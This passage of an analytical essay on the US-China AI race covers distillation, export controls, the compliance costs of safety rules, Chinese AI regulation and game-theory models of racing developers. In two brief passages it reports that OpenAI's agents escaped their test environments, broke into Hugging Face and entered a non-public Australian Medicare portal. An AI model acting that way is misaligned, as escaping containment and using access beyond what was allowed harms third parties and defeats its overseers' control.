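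Rivals have several other ways to catch up, some of which involve no wrongdoing. Researchers publish papers and blog posts, and companies release model weights. Suppliers sell training data and practice environments to leading laboratories at high prices, then to everyone else for much less a few months later. Training also gets cheaper. Abiri notes that matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

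Staff take what they know with them when they change jobs, but this probably does more to spread ideas among American companies than to carry them to China. Nearly half of the top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China, but few seem to go back. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025.

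Theft is the greatest threat to a lead because it could close the gap almost overnight. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal a model's weights or copy its outputs. He adds that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined government. This complicates the race argument, because a rule that made companies improve their security might slow them slightly but protect the lead.

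### When slowing the leader slows the follower

If Chinese companies learn from American models, they will have less to learn from when American progress slows. Matt Sheehan compares the relationship to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, according to The Conversation. The skier can keep up with the boat but slows down when the boat does.

How much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown depends on what American companies slow down. ChinaTalk first considers limiting the computing power these companies use to develop new models. By IFP's figures, halving it would shorten the lead by roughly three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

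It then considers companies that build at full speed but hold each model back for another six months of safety testing. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model, so the lead might not shrink at all. In that case, *d* in the first section's inequality would be close to zero.

The analogy has limits, because Chinese companies also have their own chips, data and researchers. If American companies stopped completely, their Chinese rivals would first catch up with the last released models, then continue more slowly on their own and eventually overtake the American companies. The water-skier argument therefore supports a slowdown or delay much better than it supports a long halt by one country.

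tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The answer may change as Chinese companies become more independent. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, although he accepted that it was falling behind as a result. He thought distillation could help a company keep closing the gap but would hardly let it pull ahead.

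American efforts to prevent distillation could have the same effect. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. Chinese developers can still buy access through resellers, and they can record the steps a coding model takes even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, which would give the United States more room to slow down. But Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress, so each month of slowing would reduce the lead by more than it would now.

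A delayed release also does little to slow a rival that steals the unreleased model. An American slowdown is safest when laboratories are secure, China is short of chips and its companies still depend on American models. At the end of 2026, China was short of chips and many of its companies still depended on American models, but the laboratories were not secure.

### Whether there is a finish line

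Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that no government or company has a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. The most definite answer is a decisive strategic advantage, gained through AI that speeds up its own development. The leading company's AI takes over more of the research and builds a better successor, which does research faster still. By the time a rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader may have made years of progress.

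Computing power becomes more valuable in this scenario because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. The gain is less than proportional, since some research has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. At that rate, the American company's lead would grow each year by almost 11 months of Chinese research, which is a large advantage but not enough to dominate within weeks.

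The leader would still need to turn better AI into power over other countries. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely, and argue that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability. A rival with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before the leader's advantage became overwhelming. Advocates of racing can reply that a sufficiently advanced AI might find a way to disable those weapons, but a rival that feared this would have a strong reason to act early.

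Other people see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that people and institutions limit how quickly a new technology changes the world. The gains from electricity went to the countries that rebuilt their factories around it, which took decades, so a head start of a few months would have made little difference. On this view, a business loses little by using a model that is seven months old.

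Parrack calculates that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China. That advantage comes from chips, so it would survive slower research as long as the United States kept its lead in chips.

So far, AI-led research gives some support to the first step of the argument for a decisive advantage. AI already helps American companies with their own research, and researchers at Chinese laboratories suspect that full self-improvement may need infrastructure that companies relying on distillation lack. If the leaders were already pulling away, however, the gap should be growing quickly. Most estimates in 2026 stayed at seven months or less. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might reach nine, but it attributed this to chip restrictions and the defences against distillation.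 (A constant gap in months can still hide a growing gap in ability when progress is speeding up, so the estimates do not rule out an early stage of the process.)

Using powerful AI has also slowed research at times. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That fits the slower, electricity-like view, in which practical problems limit the pace. But AI has spread between rivals far faster than electricity did, which makes a lead harder to keep under either view.

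### Losing, or winning unsafely

People who fear a Chinese victory have good reasons. A government with very capable AI could read every message and track every citizen. It could also replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that do not. Dictatorships have often ended when rulers lost the support of the people who enforced their power, so a dictatorship that no longer needed those people might last indefinitely. If it also led the world in AI, it could impose its wishes on other countries.

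One reply is that an American victory would give similar power to whichever president or company controlled the AI, and that a democracy can also lose its freedoms. This lowers the value of winning, though it does not make the two governments equivalent. A second reply is that Americans would gain little from an American company building the AI first if nobody could control it.

The inequality from the first section, *d* × *L* > *r* × *H*, can be used to compare losing the race with winning it unsafely. Here *L* is the harm from a Chinese victory and *H* is the harm from losing control of AI. If dropping the safeguard makes an American loss 5 percentage points less likely, someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should accept up to 5 points of added risk of losing control. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control should accept no more than 2.5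 points. To accept more than 5 points, a person would have to believe that a Chinese victory would be worse than losing control.

Nobody can measure these quantities well, and people who agree about China may still disagree about *r*. But *L* is largest in the scenario where a country wins because its AI is powerful enough to defeat every rival. Losing control of that AI would be about as bad as anything could be, so *H* is also largest in that scenario.

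The figure for *r* should exclude any risk that China would create anyway. 80,000 Hours expects China to match any worrying capability of the best American model about six months later. But faster American progress also means China gets such a model sooner.

Rivals can also use the leader's models without waiting to build their own. The Conversation cites a September 2026 Anthropic report that foreign actors, some based in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude in operations that included hacking and surveillance. Anthropic also described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Without safeguards against misuse, some of the benefit of an American lead goes to the countries it is supposed to protect against.

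The clearest accidents so far have also happened at a leading American company. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. In one case, the agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Permanent authoritarian rule after a lasting Chinese victory would be far worse than these incidents, but it is still a prediction.

### Export controls

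A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. American export controls, the main attempt to do this, focus on chips because China cannot easily make good ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. The United States has also banned sales to China of fast memory for AI chips since December 2024. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power is of little use to an AI developer without chips.

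Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports to protect the lead that Dario Amodei thinks democracies need if they are to slow down. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, wanted to sell China more chips so that its developers would keep using American technology. David Sacks agreed with Huang and pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Yet Sacks had also said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours finds, with some justification, that Sacks's two positions are hard to reconcile.

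Some evidence supports Sacks's warning that controls push China into making its own chips. Abiri notes that Chinese companies responded to the controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing power through the cloud and speeding up domestic innovation. All sides also have something to gain. Nvidia makes money from chip sales, and Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models. The New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies, though he says ethics officials approved his role.

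Many chips have reached China despite US export controls. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and design cards just below the legal limits, and smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. In January 2026 the United States also approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, although Beijing told its companies to hold off.

Renting servers abroad was the largest gap in the export controls. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and fly home with it. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. But stricter enforcement can work. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about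 80 per cent.

The Commerce Department moved to restrict rentals in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls it the Trump administration's most significant expansion of these controls. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers may have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect will not appear until 2027.

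Early signs suggest the wider crackdown on rentals is having an effect. Zhipu has reportedly delayed model releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's estimate of a nine-month gap partly reflects the same shortage. It is too early to tell how much of any widening of the gap comes from the chip shortage and how much from the defences against distillation. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which may weaken the crackdown's effect over time. Foreign Affairs warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

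IFP's figures imply that halving China's computing power would add about three months to the American lead. Few safety rules would take that long to comply with. An official who believes that every month counts should probably try to limit China's access to chips before turning to safety rules.

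## Whether safeguards slow a country down

The third premise of the race argument is that safeguards slow AI development. In June 2026 David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, warned that overregulation could erase America's lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). For that to happen, rules would have to delay American developers by most of a year while Chinese developers carried on as before.

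A rule can delay research, if a company cannot train or experiment until it complies; release, if a finished model has to wait; or sale, if some customers cannot yet buy a model that is already available. Only a delay to research clearly slows the growth of capability. A delay to release also holds up the Chinese developers who learn from American models, so its main cost may be lost revenue. ChinaTalk adds that the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

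### What each kind of safeguard delays

Reporting is probably the cheapest safeguard. Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) says the department estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Trade groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even at the higher estimate, it is hard to see how the reporting could have "hamstrung" OpenAI or Google, as Sacks said the order had.

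Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, so the reports don't delay research or release. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to file one, while the vetoed SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A short deadline does take staff time when staff are busiest. House Democrats have asked five companies for reports within 48 hours, according to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

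Testing a model before release can delay it. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that complying with the strictest draft of Europe's AI law would take five extra staff three months for a smaller model and more than five months for the largest. American state laws require less. Illinois, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or at release, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can publish the summary on the day it releases the model.

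*Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, argues that rigid requirements before release don't suit AI development because developers improve their systems through rapid testing and refinement. This is a fair objection where updates are frequent, since the Illinois duty also covers "substantially modified" models and a developer may have to repeat the work several times a year.

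From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. The auditor checks whether the company is following the law, so no particular model has to wait for the result. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed independent audits before release, which could delay a model. The price of such audits is hard to estimate because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), full audits of frontier developers did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Outside assessments were voluntary and one-off, and most assessors had no more access to the models than ordinary users.

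The closest thing to an estimate is in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), where Rinehart asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with a draft of New York's RAISE Act that included audits. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The method is shaky, and Rinehart opposed the bill. But even at $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's other article, the first year would cost about $1.1 million at most.

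Requiring a licence to release a model could delay its release for as long as officials take to decide. America has no licensing system, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Requiring a licence to train a model would matter more, because it would delay research.

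Liability mostly affects release and sale, and its cost depends on how much harm a developer causes and how cautious its lawyers are. A company that harms nobody still pays for insurance and legal advice. It may also hold back a model it thinks is dangerous, which is one of the purposes of liability.

Data and copyright rules burden research, because developers need data to train models, and complying with them or breaking them can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That is about a thousand times the compliance estimates above, but it was largely a result of the piracy, since buying the books would have cost far less. Still, if American developers needed permission for every copyrighted text and Chinese developers ignored the same rule, the Americans could lose useful data as well as money. The race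 argument is therefore more plausible against these rules than against safety reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for that year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For the largest models, The Future Society estimated compliance at about €644,000 for internal tests, €410,000 for external tests, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million, or roughly $1.6 million, which is 0.5 per cent of the training budget. (The Future Society's own figure is 0.07 per cent, because it compares the cost with the much larger sum needed to buy the chips and other hardware outright.)

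To turn this into a delay, suppose that the developer pays for compliance by using less computing power. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving of computing power costs a little over three months of progress. If compliance takes a share *s* of the budget, the delay in months is therefore about

3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

If *s* is 0.5 per cent, the delay is less than a day, compared with a measured lead of about seven months. If The Future Society's estimate is ten times too low, the delay is about eight days.

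The Future Society's cost estimate may well be too low. The group was campaigning for stricter rules, called its own sums "back-of-the-envelope", and counted only work that companies were not already doing. It also based the estimate on a draft, not the final law. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, later judged that the most intensive requirements in a draft of the European code that accompanies the law were mostly feasible for big companies (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

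Time could be a bigger problem than money. If the five testers started only after training had finished, they would delay the release of the largest models by more than five months. But developers can do much of the testing during training, and they can hire more testers. Twenty testers could finish in about six weeks if the work divided evenly, though it probably would not. Fifteen more testers would cost very little compared with a $300 million training budget. If a rich company waits five months for its tests, it has therefore either chosen to hire too few testers or found something wrong with the model.

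### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

No one can yet compare frontier developers under strict rules with similar developers under loose ones, so both sides use evidence from other industries. Supporters of regulation often cite the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead to "innovation offsets" that recover some or all of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more. For example, a factory that has to cut its pollution may find that it was wasting materials. Porter and van der Linde relied largely on examples from individual companies and industries, which show that offsets can happen but not how often.

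Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's 2017 review of the statistical evidence found that strict environmental rules had small negative effects on trade, employment, productivity and the location of factories, mainly in the short run and in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Other influences, such as transport costs and the quality of local workers, mattered much more. The rules also led to more innovation in clean technology, but the benefits did not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. This supports the view that regulation is usually cheap, but not the stronger view that it pays for itself.

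Abiri, who cites both works, leans towards the stronger view and offers newer examples. IBM reports that adopting common standards for tracking where data comes from cut the time it needed to clear data for use by 58 per cent for outside data and 62 per cent for its own. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and companies that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

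These examples prove less than Abiri suggests. IBM was describing its own programme. The companies that completed the sandbox were probably already stronger than average, which would explain some of the extra investment. The 40 per cent saving is relative to the regulator's usual approval process, so it does not show that having a process is faster than having none.

The best evidence that safeguards can cause economic harm comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left may have been neglected or intrusive, so the fall in new apps is stronger evidence of harm. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad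 Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States and found that investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, this comparison overstates the total loss, but a European government worried about competition would still count the diverted money as a loss.

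Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that digital regulation has costs, especially for smaller companies, but argues that it is not the main reason Europe lags behind America in technology. She blames fragmented and shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were all dominant well before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Her argument is compatible with the GDPR studies, because a law can halve the number of new apps without being the reason Europe has no company like Google.

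This evidence is only a rough guide to frontier AI. A factory may have years to recover from a small rise in costs, whereas AI developers measure their leads in months. On the other hand, the GDPR was hardest on small companies with little money for lawyers, and frontier developers are large and well funded. Safety work could produce something like Porter and van der Linde's offsets if it also made models more reliable, which customers would pay for. Safeguards could also save time by preventing accidents like the ones that set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

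### China regulates too

The former Google chief Eric Schmidt said in the early 2020s, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter article, quotes him but points out that Xi Jinping's 2021 campaign against technology companies cut their market value by $1 trillion.

China has also regulated AI earlier and more heavily than the United States. In 2022 it began regulating the algorithms that recommend content and required companies to submit security assessments of them to the government. Since January 2023 it has required companies to label deepfakes and prompt users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* finds some of these protections sensible but notes that the same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and dispel "rumors", which in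 practice means helping with censorship.

China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and content review before they offer a model to the public. The first draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". In the final version, regulators softened this requirement and exempted both research and models that companies do not offer to the public in China. The rules therefore delay release much more than research.

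Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while they completed its assessment. Once the paperwork had become standard, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. In July 2026 China added rules for human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents because of the new rules.

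China requires government review before release, so the claim that American developers face a rival with no rules is false. Chinese developers have still stayed within about seven months of the frontier. Nobody knows how close they would be without the rules, so the rules may still have slowed them down, and the shortage of chips makes this even harder to judge. The Chinese government seems to have thought that strict rules would hold developers back, since otherwise it would have had less reason to soften its draft.

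China's rules also deal largely with what a chatbot says in public. A developer can meet them with filters and paperwork. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operators' control takes different skills and possibly more time, so the months Chinese companies spent on censorship are a poor guide to how long American companies would need for safety.

### The case that safeguards do slow a country

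The claim that safeguards slow a country down is more convincing when it is about the combined effect of many laws. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that meets California's rules on record-keeping and bias tests. Its maker must still carry out a separate impact assessment for Colorado and an independent audit for New York City, and each place defines the key terms differently. Much of this work repeats the same checks in another format, so it may not make the tool safer. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its 2024 law. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so the projection can't be tested.

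Complying is hardest for small companies because much of the cost is fixed. According to Fortune, privacy and cybersecurity rules in California alone cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Economists working for the state estimated that a risk assessment would take a company 120 hours and cost about $6,800 in its first year, and that changes to automated decision-making would cost up to $32,810. Rinehart thinks such estimates are too low, partly because small firms have to hire consultants at higher rates. He puts the cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, but the yearly costs he quotes for it add up to less than $1 billion.

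Fortune also says that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, gives 17.22 per cent and attributes it to an EU-funded study. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the same research but says "up to 17%". The figure is for complying with Europe's AI law and is based on a typical high-risk system that cost around €170,000 to build, which puts the cost of compliance at about €29,000. That is a serious expense for a small company, but a frontier developer would spend as much on a few weeks of one researcher's time.

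American frontier laws mostly exempt small companies. California's and New York's laws treat a developer as "large" only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). They also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training such a model costs around $100 million. The two laws are similar enough that Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that frontier developers had not faced the extra burden predicted by supporters of pre-emption. That could change if more states add their own requirements, as Illinois did with its audits.

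The patchwork therefore matters more to companies that build or use ordinary AI products than to the few at the frontier. This supports the race argument much more if the race is to spread AI through the economy, where many small delays could add up, than if the race is to build superintelligence.

Delays could also compound if AI speeds up AI research. A single one-month delay leaves a developer a month behind where it would have been, however fast progress is, but a safeguard that permanently slows research reduces its lead a little more every year. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so a company that gave up 17 per cent of its computing power would do research about 9 per cent more slowly and lose just over a month each year. If Chinese developers maintained their speed, a seven-month lead would last between six and seven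 years. If the company gave up only the 0.5 per cent from the worked example, it would lose about one day a year. Even that could matter if AI-led research became so fast that a few days decided the outcome.

Some proposed safeguards would slow research on purpose, so the third premise is true of them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Dario Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" in December 2026 on AI that builds the next AI, and a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. Supporters of such a rule have to show either that the reduction in risk is worth the lost time or that competitors would slow down too, because low compliance costs would not answer the race argument.

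## Why competing developers cut safety in simple models

Developers may drop even a cheap safeguard if they expect their rivals to drop it. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models are much too simple to forecast an accident, but they help explain what makes a race more dangerous. One major factor is how much each side fears the other's victory.

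### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

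A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams, meaning how much each minds a rival's safe win. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

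Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains from cutting safety only if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

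*s* = Δ/*e*

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

For example, if Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.5. That would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. If *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

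In this equilibrium (a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own), the second team never wins, but the most capable team still cuts safety because it could otherwise lose. The most capable team would also have won if every team had taken full precautions, so the teams accept a large risk of disaster without changing who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. If μ and *e* are both 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second-best team. With *n* teams, that lead averages 1/(*n* + 1), so the average risk is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to about 42 and 67 per cent.

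With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both take full precautions. In equilibrium, the expected payoff is only about 0.17, according to the formula that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses to study profit-sharing between developers. Both teams would therefore be better off if they were forced to take full precautions.

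### What the model implies for the race argument

A safety rule that binds every team sets a minimum value for *s* without changing the order in which they finish. A rule that binds only the leader can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose again that Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 1, and that a law makes the leader choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The second team can now win with a safety level of just under 0.2, so the leader loses and the risk of disaster rises from 70 to about 80 per cent. The race argument is most convincing in this case, because a well-meant rule causes a more reckless rival to win. But this happens only if the required safety level is higher than Δ/*e*. A rule that required 0.25 would change nothing, since the leader already chooses 0.3.

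Whether real safeguards exceed that limit depends on how much time they take. One unit of capability in the model is the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If the United States is seven months ahead of China and dropping every precaution would save it less than seven months, then Δ is more than 1 and the leader can take every precaution and still win, at any level of enmity the model allows. The compliance estimates in the previous section, for reporting and testing, are mostly far below seven months. But full safety might need research that takes years, and American companies may lead one another by only a few weeks. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about competition between American companies, which a national law could bind, than about competition with China.

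Race framing affects enmity, *e*, which is roughly the harm from losing divided by the harm from an accident (*L* and *H* in the first section's inequality). Someone who comes to believe that a rival's victory would end freedom everywhere will have a higher *e* than someone who expects to lose some export sales.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in the derivation above the leader's safety depends only on the second team's enmity. If the United States leads and China is second, how cautious the American team can be without losing its lead depends on how bad the Chinese team thinks an American victory would be. American speeches about global dominance could therefore make the race more dangerous for Americans even if they changed nobody's mind at home. The model cannot show how much such speeches affect Chinese fears.

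### Knowing where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
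| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When two teams know they are close, each can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to cut safety, because it might be so far ahead or behind that the cut would not affect the result. If it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely.

Complete ignorance is never riskier than the alternatives, but the last row of the table shows that once a team knows its own capability, learning its rival's can reduce the danger. At low enmity, a leader that sees a large gap knows it can be careful and still win, whereas a leader that knows only its own capability has to allow for a strong rival. The general claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases as teams know more is therefore too strong.

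The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) varies how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

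This is some reason to favor openness about capabilities if AI is like an ordinary technology, where a slightly better product wins a few more customers. It is a much weaker reason if the first country to reach superintelligence takes everything. Nobody could now restore complete ignorance of rivals' capabilities, since developers publish their test results and outsiders rank their models every month. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

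### When unsafe play is better for everyone

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model with many rounds to look for conditions in which regulation would do more harm than good. In each round, a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE reduces the team's payoff and moves it forward at a speed of 1. Playing UNSAFE avoids that loss and moves the team forward at a higher speed, *s*. Teams earn a small benefit in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned to a setback, and a team that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk.

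Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy the strategy of whoever is earning more, instead of assuming that teams reason perfectly. A player's strategy is to always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or start with SAFE and then copy the opponent's previous move.

If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe teams expect half the prize each. So do two unsafe teams, but they reach it *s* times as fast, which makes it worth *s* times as much per round, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Both teams are therefore better off safe only if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

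*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But safe play needs a higher risk than that to spread through the population. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. Over one race against each kind of opponent, an unsafe team expects one and a half prizes and a safe team only half a prize, before counting speed and setbacks. Unsafe play therefore has a threefold advantage, and safe play spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

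If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, teams choose safety without regulation because the danger to themselves is so great. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play takes over, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, unsafe play is better for all of them. For example, at a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe teams each earn 1.2 times as much per round as two safe teams (1.5 × 0.8), so enforcing safety would make both worse off.

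This gives formal support to the view that safety rules can do more harm than good. However, Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the competitors. They report that the thresholds hold even if one competitor's setback hurts the others, but a failed AI system could also hurt people outside the race. A team in the model can't lose more than it has gained, whereas the accidents that worry critics of racing could do far more damage than the prize was worth.

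Han and colleagues favor risk-taking even more in their conclusions about long races. When the final prize is far away, the benefits in each round matter more, and cautious strategies often take over by themselves. In the main example, two safe teams each earn 2 per round and give up 1 for safety, while two unsafe teams each keep the full 2 if they aren't caught. Both teams therefore do better if both skip safety, until the risk of a setback reaches about 50 per cent, and they suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking in some of these cases.

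That threshold follows from the assumption that safety costs half of what a team earns. If safety cost only 1 per cent of earnings, unsafe play would be better for both teams only if the risk were below about 1 per cent. The previous section's estimates for frontier developers are much closer to 1 per cent than to half, although they compare compliance costs with training budgets, not earnings.

Adding competitors makes short races worse. With more than two teams, regulation helps across a wider range of risks, and teams no longer choose safety by themselves at any level of risk. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

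### Rivals that can wait or catch up

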